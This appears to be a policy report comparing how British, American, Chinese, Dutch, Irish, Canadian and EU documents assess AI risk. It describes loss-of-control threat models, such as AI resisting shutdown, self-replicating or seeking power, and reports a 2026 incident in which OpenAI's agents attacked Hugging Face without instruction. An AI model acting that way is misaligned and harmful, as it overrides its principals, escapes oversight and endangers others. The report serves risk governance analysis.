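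The strategy's AI agenda is to build national capacity, speed up adoption and improve understanding of the security risks. Under the heading "Pursue asymmetric advantage", which means using special strengths against larger competitors, ministers cited the AI Security Institute as a prime example. They called it the world's largest government team dedicated to AI security. This supports the case for funding the institute, but it also gives ministers a reason to judge it by the influence it brings Britain as well as by the risks it reduces.

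The UK Government promised over £1 billion for biosecurity centres and £15 billion for nuclear warheads, but gave no sum for the AI Security Institute or for preparing for an AI accident. It also promised to increase state-controlled computing power for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers designed the strategy to last for the whole Parliament, so the incidents of July 2026 do not automatically lead to a new one.

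### American documents since 2023

The Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires from US intelligence agencies, concentrates on the most serious threats over roughly the next year. In 2023 the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms or prevent dangerous outcomes. This was close to treating AI as a hazard, although they gave the subject little space.

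ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) placed more emphasis on adversaries. It reported that China was trying to speed up its progress in AI and other fields through investment, recruitment, cyber operations and theft, and that China's army was studying AI for missile guidance and target identification. According to The Cipher Brief, agency chiefs also testified that AI had increased the threat of election disinformation in a year with more than 60 elections around the world. The concern about norms remained, and AIP's *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* quotes a warning that new technologies were spreading "at a rate that makes it challenging" for companies and governments to keep up.

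In March 2025, under President Trump, the agencies moved drug cartels and other criminals to the front of their threat assessment and dropped the section on climate change. They discussed AI mostly as part of the threat from China, which they said planned to become "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". The same year, the Defense Intelligence Agency put AI first in a list of developments that were changing the nature of conflict, according to beSpacific's *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*.

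BISI sees the 2026 assessment as a structural shift towards treating technological rivalry as geopolitical competition. The 2024 edition already had a section called "Disruptive Technology" and covered China's technological ambitions. The 2026 chapter differs mainly in being more prominent and placing more emphasis on leadership. The agencies wrote that leading in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", and that China, the most capable competitor, wants to take the lead by 2030. They also noted that armies had already used AI in recent wars to influence targeting, and that it could help design weapons.

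In two sentences, the agencies described AI as a danger in itself. In one, they called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". In the other, they called for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before militaries and intelligence agencies deploy AI widely. This is more explicit than anything in the British strategy, but they did not explain how people might lose control, how likely that was or who should prevent it.

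The assessment also discusses AI separately from other threats. The cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups without mentioning AI. The section on weapons of mass destruction discusses synthetic biology and gene editing but not AI, so the public US assessment doesn't address whether AI makes a biological attack more likely. Defense One noted that disinformation was missing from the discussion of AI, although the agencies do list it among Russia's tools. British officials, by contrast, ask how AI changes each risk on their register.

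Timing explains some of this, because the agencies used information available up to 14 March 2026, about three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos and four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The next edition, due in early 2027 on the usual schedule, would be the first since those events. The focus on the coming year explains less, because the agencies still included China's aim for 2030.

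The White House's National Security Strategy, released in December 2025, is more one-sided, presenting AI as an opportunity and hardly at all as a hazard. The administration wanted American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". A commentary in The National Interest (2026) judged the analysis in the March threat assessment better than the strategy's, but criticized the agencies for hedging on the most pressing threats.

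### AI beside other dangers

The table compares the treatment of four dangers in two strategies and two threat assessments.

| Danger | US threat assessment, 2024 | UK strategy, June 2025 | US strategy, December 2025 | US threat assessment, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Within "Disruptive Technology" and the chapter on China | A prize first, with risks to prepare for | A field in which to lead | One page near the front; not a top concern |
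| Nuclear weapons | Under weapons of mass destruction and individual states | A threat that is "once again growing" | A reason for a modern deterrent and missile defence | A top concern, with other weapons of mass destruction |
| Pandemics | Own section on health security | A threat on the horizon, with money for biosecurity | Not a listed priority | No section; Ebola and mpox appear under Africa |
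| Climate change | Own section | A threat to security, food and finance | An "ideology" to reject | No section; extreme weather appears as a cause of migration |

The intelligence agencies dropped the sections on pandemics and climate change from their threat assessments between 2024 and 2026, although neither danger had gone away. Changes of government clearly affect what the agencies emphasise, so AI's move towards the front of the assessments is only modest evidence that the agencies think it has become more dangerous.

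The 2024 edition also weakens the defence that a threat assessment can cover only hostile actors, because it covered drought and natural epidemics, which nobody plans. Even in 2026, the agencies warned that advances in biotechnology could lead to the accidental release of pathogens, and that the war in Ukraine could inadvertently escalate into a conflict between Russia and NATO. They could cover an accidental loss of control over AI in the same way.

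Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to AI because governments both fear and build them. The U.S. Intelligence Community assesses rivals' nuclear arsenals and the danger that a crisis will escalate. On AI, it has written mainly about rivals' capabilities.

American intelligence agencies mostly watch foreigners, but many of the most advanced AI laboratories are American, so the agencies may know more about a Chinese company's plans than about a containment failure in California. Executive Order 14409 put the National Security Agency in charge of measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models, which could narrow that gap, though not for accidents in general.

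### The Gladstone report

The US State Department had paid for a much more alarming report. In late 2022 it hired Gladstone AI, a small company that briefed officials on AI, under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone published the study, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024, after speaking to more than 200 people, including officials, security specialists and employees of leading AI laboratories.

Gladstone identified two main dangers. People could use advanced AI as a weapon, for example in cyber or biological attacks. Developers could also lose control of a system at least as capable as a human. Loss of control is a concern because an AI system can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it stays switched on and has more resources. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist being shut down or having its goals changed, even if nobody had designed it to. In the worst case, Gladstone wrote,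 advanced AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

Gladstone argued that competition between laboratories made both dangers worse, because companies had an incentive to put speed ahead of safety and security. It recommended immediate safeguards, then a new federal agency to license the training of powerful models. It said Congress should make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power without permission, and that the agency could set the limit just above the level used for the leading models of the time. Gladstone also wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone can copy the weights once they are public.

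Gladstone's report drew on interviews with laboratory staff, who could describe security failures that their employers would not publish. Many spoke anonymously, so outsiders could not check their accounts or tell how typical they were. Some staff privately estimated a 4 to 20 per cent chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, but Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased.

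No such event occurred in 2024, but that is little evidence for or against the estimates, because even if the true chance had been 20 per cent, there would have been a four in five chance of no event. The estimates are weak regardless, because nobody selected the respondents systematically or showed how they had reached their figures.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training. A fixed limit that is safe when set could allow a dangerous model a few years later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

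The State Department confirmed that it had commissioned the work but said the report did not represent the government's views. The White House pointed to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked. Federal policy has since moved away from Gladstone's main proposal. The 2026 executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

In November 2024, eight months after Gladstone's report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave almost the opposite advice. The commission, which Congress created to study relations with China, recommended a publicly funded "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of mental work. This would mean entering the kind of race that Gladstone had identified as a cause of the danger.

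### What the competition framing does

Competition gets governments to pay attention to AI, because a finance ministry understands the risk of falling behind China, even if it may hesitate to fund work on an accident that has never happened. Some of the money spent on competing can end up paying for safety, as it did with Britain's AI taskforce, and a government with its own computers and experts can better test dangerous models.

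The drawback is that slower progress itself begins to look like the danger. A British technology secretary called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. She said the choice was between a Britain that shapes its own AI future and one left at its mercy. On that view, a delay to fix a safety problem does obvious harm for a benefit that is hard to see.

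An invented example shows the kind of calculation that is missing. Suppose a government gives its companies a 70 per cent chance of building the most powerful AI first and a less careful rival a 30 per cent chance. The chance of a catastrophic accident is 3 per cent if its companies build it first and 6 per cent if the rival does. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.9 per cent.

The government then holds its companies back for six months to improve safety. The chance of an accident if they lead falls to 2 per cent, but the rival's chance of leading rises to 34 per cent. The overall chance of an accident falls to 3.4 per cent (0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 6), so the delay is worthwhile on this measure. It would increase the overall chance of an accident only if it raised the rival's chance of leading above 47.5 per cent.

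The calculation leaves out the harm a hostile government could do with the most powerful AI. Including it would make delay less attractive. But the calculation does show that officials need to know both China's chance of leading and the chance of an accident at home. Intelligence agencies give them evidence about the first and almost none about the second, so officials who rely on those assessments can see the possible harm from a delay but can't judge the possible benefit.

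### Whether leadership is a safeguard

Supporters of the competitive approach reply that leading is a way to make AI safe. A country well ahead can delay a dangerous model, while one level with its rival may feel it can't. The leader also has more influence over technical standards, and its testers are more likely to see the most advanced systems early. If the leading developers are in a democracy, courts, journalists and legislators can hold them to account. Anyone who expects the rival to be reckless has good reason to want that lead.

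This is a serious argument, but it depends on somebody using the lead for safety. A government that won't give up even a month of its lead gets no safety from it. The incidents of 2026 are discouraging because the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened at companies in the country that was ahead. They show that technical leadership did not give American developers reliable control of their own systems, though they don't prove that Chinese laboratories would have done better.

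A lead in AI can also encourage the race it is supposed to make safer. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that America's position in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". If rivals respond by spending more and moving faster, the leader may have to keep accelerating to preserve the time it hoped to spend on safety.

The argument works differently for Britain, which nobody expects to overtake the United States or China. The UK Government accepts that it cannot always be fully independent in frontier technology and will need access to American systems. Expertise in testing is one of the few things Britain can offer in return, which gives ministers a competitive reason to invest in safety. However, Trump's interruption of British access in September 2026 showed how little leverage that expertise may bring.

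The case for leadership as a safeguard depends heavily on how careful the rival is. If the rival in the example were exactly as careful as the government's own companies were before the delay, with a 3 per cent chance of an accident, the delay could not increase the overall chance of an accident, even if the rival took the lead. The March 2026 assessment covers China's talent, data, funding and ambitions in AI, but not how Chinese developers or officials manage its dangers.

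## AI risk in China's national security policy and technical standards

Chinese officials have written a good deal about managing the dangers of AI, but they have not published a scored list of national risks like the UK's. Other documents serve some of the same purposes. The Communist Party's security doctrine determines which fields matter to the state, and a national emergency plan assigns duties in a crisis. The fullest account of AI risk comes from a technical committee whose advice is not legally binding.

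### The holistic national security concept

Xi Jinping proposed a "holistic approach to national security" on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central Commission for National Security, a Party body he chairs. The approach extends far beyond defence. *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper the State Council Information Office published in May 2025, lists 20 fields, including nuclear weapons and energy, food, culture, the deep sea, data and AI. It was the first document of its kind China had released to the public, according to *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto, 2025).

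The list "adjusts dynamically as the country develops", and the white paper sets no threshold of likelihood or harm for adding a field. Xi's 2014 list had 11 fields, and the Party's November 2021 resolution on its history named 16. Neither included AI. The white paper's list adds finance, food, AI and data, so AI must have been added between the resolution and the white paper.

A national security field is much broader than an entry in the British register. It gives officials a reason to write laws and standards on a subject, but doesn't require them to describe an emergency or estimate its likelihood. Because the list has 20 fields, inclusion is also weak evidence of priority. The State Council Information Office explicitly ranks only political security, which comes first and above all means keeping the Party in power.

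In the white paper, officials call new technology "double-edged" and write that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring unpredictable risks that could reshape global security. They admit that governance has not kept pace with these technologies. They report emergency response plans and vaccine research for biological risks, and supervision of all facilities and materials for nuclear risks. For AI, they report a system of regulation and assessment and faster work on legislation, but they do not mention an emergency plan.

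### AI in the national emergency plan

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new *National Emergency Response Plan* (2025) in February 2025 to replace one from 2005. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order. The plan does not list AI as a type of incident in any of the four categories, though the accident category includes cyber, data and information security incidents alongside industrial and nuclear accidents.

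The Chinese plan mentions AI safety once, in a list of things that local governments and departments should monitor for early signs of an emergency. The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets. This resembles the British treatment of AI as a source of other emergencies, although the Chinese plan creates a general duty to watch for them. The plan doesn't specify what to monitor for AI safety, so officials could reasonably look at model tests, service failures or social media posts. Seismologists, by contrast, have instruments and a long record of earthquakes.

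The plan also names the bodies that coordinate each kind of response. The health commission leads on health emergencies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on cyber, data and information security. If AI agents broke into a hospital's computers, the CAC would probably coordinate the technical response. The CAC also controls what people may publish online, so it would be responsible both for containing the agents and for managing much of the news about them. British ministers, by contrast, named no coordinating body when an MP asked about loss of control in early 2026.

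Chinese officials grade accidents, natural disasters and health emergencies on four levels, according to the harm to society and the area affected. They also issue warnings in four colours, based on how urgent a threat is, how it is developing and how much damage it could do. Unlike the British scale, neither measures likelihood over a period of years.

Under the plan, officials are to raise the response level decisively for events that are improbable, dangerous and outside normal experience. British assessors exclude such extremes. The instruction would be useful in a serious AI accident, but it applies once an emergency is under way, so it doesn't require anyone to prepare an AI scenario beforehand.

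The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Approaches to scenario construction for emergency plans* (2025), a voluntary national standard that took effect on 1 July 2026, comes closer to the British method. Planners select and develop a scenario, work out the tasks it would create, check whether they have the capabilities to carry them out, and then revise the plan. Like the Royal Academy of Engineering's preparedness approach, this gives planners a list of missing capabilities without requiring a precise probability. A ministry could use the same steps to plan for an AI accident.

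China's emergency services also rely on AI. In *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (Jiang, 2025), an official calls the Jiu'an model the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. A failure of the model during a flood would worsen an emergency that AI had not caused.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, as well as technical monitoring. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The same article also commits it to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, but sets no specific standard for developers to meet.

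### TC260's catalogue of AI risks

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. It published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, after a year in which AI had advanced beyond expectation, according to the preface. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

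Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks in three groups. The examples below come from two accounts of the text, Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

| Group | Source of the harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | Weaknesses in the technology | Biased training data, false outputs, decisions that nobody can explain |
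| Application risks | How people use or misuse AI | Deepfakes, failures in critical infrastructure, access to knowledge about weapons |
| Derivative risks | Wider effects on society and the environment | Lost jobs, electricity and water use, emotional dependence, AI competing with people for control |

The two accounts disagree about the third group. Jiang, who writes for the state newspaper China Daily, calls it new, while Geopolitechs attributes all three groups to version 1.0. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* supports Jiang, since its outline of version 1.0 puts loss of control under applications. The heading therefore seems to be new, but version 1.0 already covered much of its content, including changing attitudes to employment and the possibility of AI escaping human control. Counting new headings would exaggerate how much Chinese thinking changed in a year.

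### Loss of control and misuse in version 2.0

China's AI Safety Governance Framework does not rule out sudden leaps in intelligence, after which AI might begin "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power" and then compete with humanity for control. By contrast, the AI entry in Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't mention loss of control.

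Evaluators can check whether a model copies itself to another computer or obtains resources it was not given, but the passage groups these behaviors with self-awareness, for which there is no accepted test. An AI system wouldn't need to be self-aware to cause an emergency.

Version 2.0 covers prevention in more detail than version 1.0. It adds a governance principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins by requiring that people keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. One-click control works only if somebody notices the problem and the system is still running where the operator can stop it. It would not have helped in the first days of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

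Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two senses of the term: a system fails to follow its rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer manage the system. The first sense has the same problem as British ministers' definition, because it could include an ordinary software fault.

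The most specific warning about misuse concerns weapons. AI models learn from very broad collections of text, which may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some models can also search outside documents while answering a question. Terrorists might use a model's knowledge or its search ability to learn how to make a weapon.

Sheehan and Singer report that one proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. This would keep a model from learning the material in training, but the model could still find and explain a document it had never seen. To prevent that, a developer would also have to control what the model can search and which questions it answers.

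Version 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights. Defects in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain it for crime. The document's main remedy is better assessment of how flaws spread. That seems inadequate for deliberate misuse, since the original developer can't switch off a copy on a criminal's computer. This gap matters because Chinese companies publish many of these models and the government has generally encouraged them to.

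### Grading systems instead of scenarios

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, identifies risk grading as one of the framework's main changes. A grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The method is still general, and TC260 wants each sector's regulator to adapt it.

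Unlike a British assessor, who scores an event, a Chinese regulator using this method would grade an AI system. A bank regulator could use the grade to decide which products need the strictest checks. A hospital couldn't use it to work out how likely a failure was or how many patients it would affect.

The second and third factors could also lead a regulator to underrate the risk of laboratory accidents. An experimental agent with a few dozen users inside a company is small in scale, and its use may look harmless, yet the July 2026 attack began with agents that were being tested. A regulator who weighted the three factors equally could grade such an agent below a customer service system with 100 million users. Sector regulators could avoid this by treating a very high level of intelligence as enough for the top grade.

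### How guidance becomes a rule

The framework is not binding. In Geopolitechs' translation, the CAC's announcement calls version 2.0 a technical document. The first version applies mainly to private companies, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

Companies still have reason to read the framework closely. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk guidance of the US standards institute, NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster.

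Standards for the gravest risks will be harder to write than labelling standards. Inspectors can see whether a video carries a label, but enforcing a rule against losing control of a model requires a test that the model can't recognise or exploit, and testing is immature in China as elsewhere. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, acknowledged in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that testing AI is harder than testing conventional software security and that existing management methods suit AI poorly.

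### The British and Chinese systems compared

| Function | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a risk | Register entries with scenarios; AI is a chronic risk without one | Broad security fields, plus nearly 30 AI risks in TC260's framework |
| Making somebody act | Lead departments must plan for listed risks | The emergency plan assigns coordinators; the framework advises developers and users |
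| Measuring | Likelihood and impact of a scenario | Severity of an incident; intelligence, use and scale of an AI system |
| Keeping secret | The full assessment and some individual scores | Any national estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is |

Chinese agencies may well rank risks internally, but outsiders can't see such a ranking or compare where it places AI and pandemics. Under the emergency plan, local governments regularly analyse threats to public safety and inform the public when they consider it necessary. The rules are stricter after an emergency begins. Local officials must not delay or falsify reports to their superiors, and the authorities should normally hold a first press conference within 24 hours.

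Britain publishes risk scores for floods and pandemics that anyone can challenge, which gives its public a clear advantage over China's. The advantage is much smaller for AI, which has no score in Britain either. China's official description of loss of control is more detailed, but Britain has published more evidence from government tests.

### Catastrophic risk or political stability

One reading is that Chinese officials take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Version 2.0 directly names weapons and loss of control and proposes measures against both. In commentaries that Jiang describes, Hong Yanqing, a law professor, and Wang Yingchun, a researcher at a state-backed AI laboratory, connect the new text to human survival. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, part of the Party's training system, uses the image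 of an AI "Chernobyl" to argue for safety thresholds and worst-case planning, although a student's article is not policy.

Sheehan and Singer reasonably conclude that the framework's main audience is in China. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly met, and used the first version to plan Chinese standards. It also issued both versions in English and tied them to Xi's international initiative, which could suggest a diplomatic purpose.

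The other reading is that political stability and control of content come first. The white paper tells officials to view every other field of security from the standpoint of political security, and to stop non-political risks from becoming political ones. When Xi explained in 2013 why China needed a national security commission, he cited pressure to protect political security and social stability at home, according to a collection of his statements from Lanzhou University (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* counts more than 70 uses of the Chinese character for "stable" in the white paper. The count alone is weak evidence, since a government could also want stability after an earthquake. The regulatory record is stronger evidence, since Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content had been the main force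 behind China's binding AI rules up to October 2025.

Economic growth also competes with AI risk for officials' attention. In August 2025, a month before version 2.0, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set adoption targets for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China presented in July, acknowledges unprecedented risks but opens with sections on opportunity, innovation and wider use. In the white paper, Chinese officials treat a lack of development as itself a danger to security, much as their British and American counterparts treat falling behind a rival.

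The two readings are partly compatible, because an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control, but they conflict over openness. After an accident at a Chinese laboratory, foreign developers would want to know quickly what had failed, while officials told to prevent political damage would have a reason to keep the details inside the government.

The binding rules are better evidence of priorities than the framework's vocabulary, and they support the second reading. Chinese policy does address catastrophic risk, but mostly in guidance. A compulsory test of whether AI models can replicate themselves or help with weapons would be good evidence that this had changed, as would a national emergency plan for an accident that starts inside an AI company.

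## AI in the risk assessments of the EU and other countries

The Netherlands, Ireland and Canada, like Britain, get most of their frontier AI from companies abroad, but the three governments treat AI quite differently in their risk assessments. Dutch intelligence services describe it mainly as strengthening existing threats, Ireland includes it in a list of strategic risks, and a Canadian government survey ranked an AI disaster sixth among possible disruptions. The EU has promised a single assessment that would draw on all its members' work.

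### Dutch scenarios and a separate analysis of AI

The Dutch *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse*, or government-wide risk analysis, is the closest of these documents to the British register. Analysts write scenarios for the main threats to the country and score them for likelihood and impact. The main difference is that British departments score the risks they are responsible for, whereas the Dutch government uses the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid (ANV), an independent network of experts. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) commissioned the latest edition, which went to parliament on 16 October 2026, according to the covering letter in 1848.nl's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026* (2026).

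Outside experts have less reason than a ministry to play down a danger the ministry is unprepared for. Their scenarios can also cause political trouble. In one from 2026, a "radical anti-establishment party" wins local elections and takes a majority on a handful of councils. In *De Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026*, Van Houwelingen (2026) questioned the justice minister about it on behalf of the right-wing party Forum for Democracy. An AI scenario could be just as awkward if it named an American developer whose models the government uses. A vaguer scenario would avoid this, but planners would learn less from it.

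The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid publishes a full analysis only every few years and reviews it in between. Its 2022 *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse* followed several earlier formats, the first of which examined a few threats each year. In *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024*, the network looked for recent developments that might change the threats in the 2022 edition. This kind of review suits AI because analysts can ask what has changed without rescoring every scenario.

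In December 2024 the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the NCTV also published a separate analysis of AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). It uses the country's six national security interests, including the international legal order, and covers effects such as disinformation, extremist propaganda and discriminatory decisions by AI systems. The services concluded that AI very likely strengthens existing threats.

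The Dutch services, like the British, treat AI as an amplifier of other threats, but they assessed it for the whole country at once, while in Britain each risk owner considers AI separately. The Dutch approach is better at revealing a technology that contributes a little to many threats. Like the British forecasts on cyber attacks, though, it does not estimate how large the effect is.

The services also considered AI that might independently gain control over people. They wrote that this was not a threat to national security for the time being, and that the chance of it affecting national security was "zeer gering" (very small). In September 2026, Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, quoted that judgement to ministers and asked whether the attack on Hugging Face had led them to revise it (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

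The attack doesn't directly contradict the judgement, because OpenAI's agents broke into computers and did not gain control over people. But the services had also expected AI's influence on national security to depend mostly on malicious people using it deliberately, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One incident can't disprove a forecast about what would mostly happen, but it does expose a gap in an analysis that concentrates on attackers. Nicolaï asked which Dutch or European authorities could detect, investigate and stop a dangerous AI system that was a private company's product and had no hostile actor directing it.

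By November 2026, the annual Dutch cyber assessment, NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), had the subtitle "AI accelerates, deepens and broadens the threat". It found that Dutch organisations were improving their defences more slowly than states and criminals were improving their attacks, and it expected AI to strengthen the threat further in the coming years. It concluded that a cyber incident that disrupted Dutch society was now only a matter of time.

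A planner can't turn "when, not whether" into a likelihood score, because it gives no timeframe. An event with a 2 per cent chance each year and one with a 20 per cent chance will both almost certainly happen eventually, but the chance of it happening within five years is about 10 per cent for the first and 67 per cent for the second.

### Ireland's strategic list

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's office, has published an overview of strategic risks almost every year since 2014, according to the OECD's *Country case study Ireland*. The Department of Defence runs a separate assessment on a three-year cycle. A statement that AI is "in Ireland's National Risk Assessment" could therefore refer to either document.

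Ireland's strategic overview, *National Risk Assessment 2024* (Department of the Taoiseach, 2024), groups 24 risks under five headings. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is listed first under technology, which also has separate entries for cyber security, energy security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Risks under the other headings include housing, the future direction of the EU and instability in Northern Ireland.

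Many of these are lasting conditions or trends, so officials could add AI without describing an emergency. The closest British equivalent is the Chronic Risks Analysis, where AI also has its own entry. But Ireland's list mixes sudden and gradual risks. Extreme weather and climate change appear under the same heading, and pandemics share an entry with antimicrobial resistance.

In the 2023 edition, AI came under the wider theme of disruptive technologies, one of 25 themes. LBC's *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns* (2023) describes two of the dangers officials gave: AI could reshape jobs, and people could use it to create conspiracy theories that led to political instability. The 2024 edition put AI in the title of an entry, which made it easier to find. This is only modest evidence that officials thought the danger had grown, because the new entry still covered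 other technologies.

A list like this can be useful without probabilities. The Irish government began its list partly to guard against "group think", and points out that the first edition highlighted the risk of Brexit in 2014, two years before the British referendum. A minister who read it had time to ask how Brexit would affect trade, even without knowing how the vote would go. Listing AI early could help a government in the same way if officials use the time to investigate the risk.

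The title "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is less useful for planning an emergency response because it identifies no event that an official could analyse. The Irish Times' *'Mass influx' of refugees due to European war seen as potential risk* (March 2024) reported on an Irish assessment that did rate likelihood and impact. The assessment's worst case for gas supplies was a coordinated attack on both pipelines that connect Ireland to the UK. An energy official can calculate how much gas such an attack would cut off and which users would lose it first.

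By March 2026, the Irish government had published no strategic risk assessment since 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026). A critic of the government said it had decided it did not need one for 2025 or 2026. Ireland's 2024 assessment gave AI a more prominent place than Britain's register did, but officials had last revised it before any of the incidents of 2026.

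### The Irish assessment of AI in public bodies

The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) is the country's newest official assessment of AI. It covers only the cyber risks that public bodies take on when they use AI. Officials reviewed the literature, surveyed organisations, interviewed staff and wrote risk scenarios for each stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement.

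Most of the organisations surveyed planned to expand their use of AI over the next twelve months, but few had monitoring designed for it. Half of the organisations gave only some employees access to cloud-based language models. Officials regarded this as sensible caution in some cases, but in others it increased the risk that staff would use unapproved tools without their managers' knowledge, and an attack on those tools would be hard for managers to notice.

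The assessment pays particular attention to AI agents, which often have elevated access rights and connect directly to databases and other software. An attacker who takes control of one could therefore steal data or disrupt services across an organisation. A hospital can respond by listing its agents and removing any access they don't need. This would also limit the harm if an agent exceeded its instructions without an attacker's involvement. It would do little against an agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory and attacked the hospital from outside, a scenario outside the assessment's scope.

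### Canada's survey of disruptions

Canadian officials came closer to ranking AI against other dangers. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, which describes possible disruptions as if they had already happened. Around 500 officials, foresight experts and others judged each disruption's likelihood, impact and possible timing, and considered which other disruptions it would make more likely.

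One disruption, "Artificial Intelligence runs wild", ranked sixth for combined likelihood and impact, according to Canadian Government Executive (2025), a magazine for public servants. It ranked below cyber attacks that disable critical infrastructure and a world run by billionaires, and above the collapse of healthcare systems. MobileSyrup, a technology news site, reports that respondents thought AI could run wild in six years, around 2030, and the cyber attacks could come in four.

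AI ranks sixth, but the false information it generates also contributes to the top-ranked disruption, a world in which people cannot tell what is true. As in the American study of catastrophic risks, AI's rank depends on whether readers classify disasters by type or by cause.

The question about connections is the best feature of the Canadian method because it records the possibility that one disruption could set off several others. The answers are still opinions, and some respondents probably knew little about AI, so a survey of this kind can't establish whether the worries it finds across a government are justified.

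A combined ranking can also depend on whether likelihood and impact scores are added or multiplied, which readers may not notice. Suppose respondents give one disruption 5 out of 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and another 3 and 3.5. Adding the scores puts the first disruption ahead, by 7 to 6.5, but multiplying them puts the second ahead, by 10.5 to 10. Small differences in rank, such as between sixth and seventh place, therefore deserve little weight. Planners also can't calculate a five-year likelihood from the survey, because an answer such as "it could happen in six years" doesn't give a probability.

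Policy Horizons Canada returned to the subject in February 2025 with *Foresight on AI*, which offers ten insights and invites readers to question their assumptions about how AI will develop and where it could cause the most unexpected disruption. This resembles the exercises in Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis. It may help officials think more widely about AI, but it doesn't identify which department should act first.

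### What EU law requires and what the Commission has promised

EU governments must assess their national risks under the 2013 decision that set up the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which member states help one another in disasters. Every three years they send the European Commission a summary of their main risks. For those that could cross borders, they also describe their priorities for prevention and preparedness. The decision lets them choose which hazards to include, so it doesn't require them to assess AI.

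In a brief on updating the EU's overview of disaster risks, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a thorough analysis of critical risks, including "new threats like AI". Its next report, *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* (July 2025), examines 47 natural and human-induced risks, with attention to unlikely, high-impact events and risks that cross borders. The Centre wrote it as evidence for the EU's new preparedness policy, separately from the official assessment of risks and threats.

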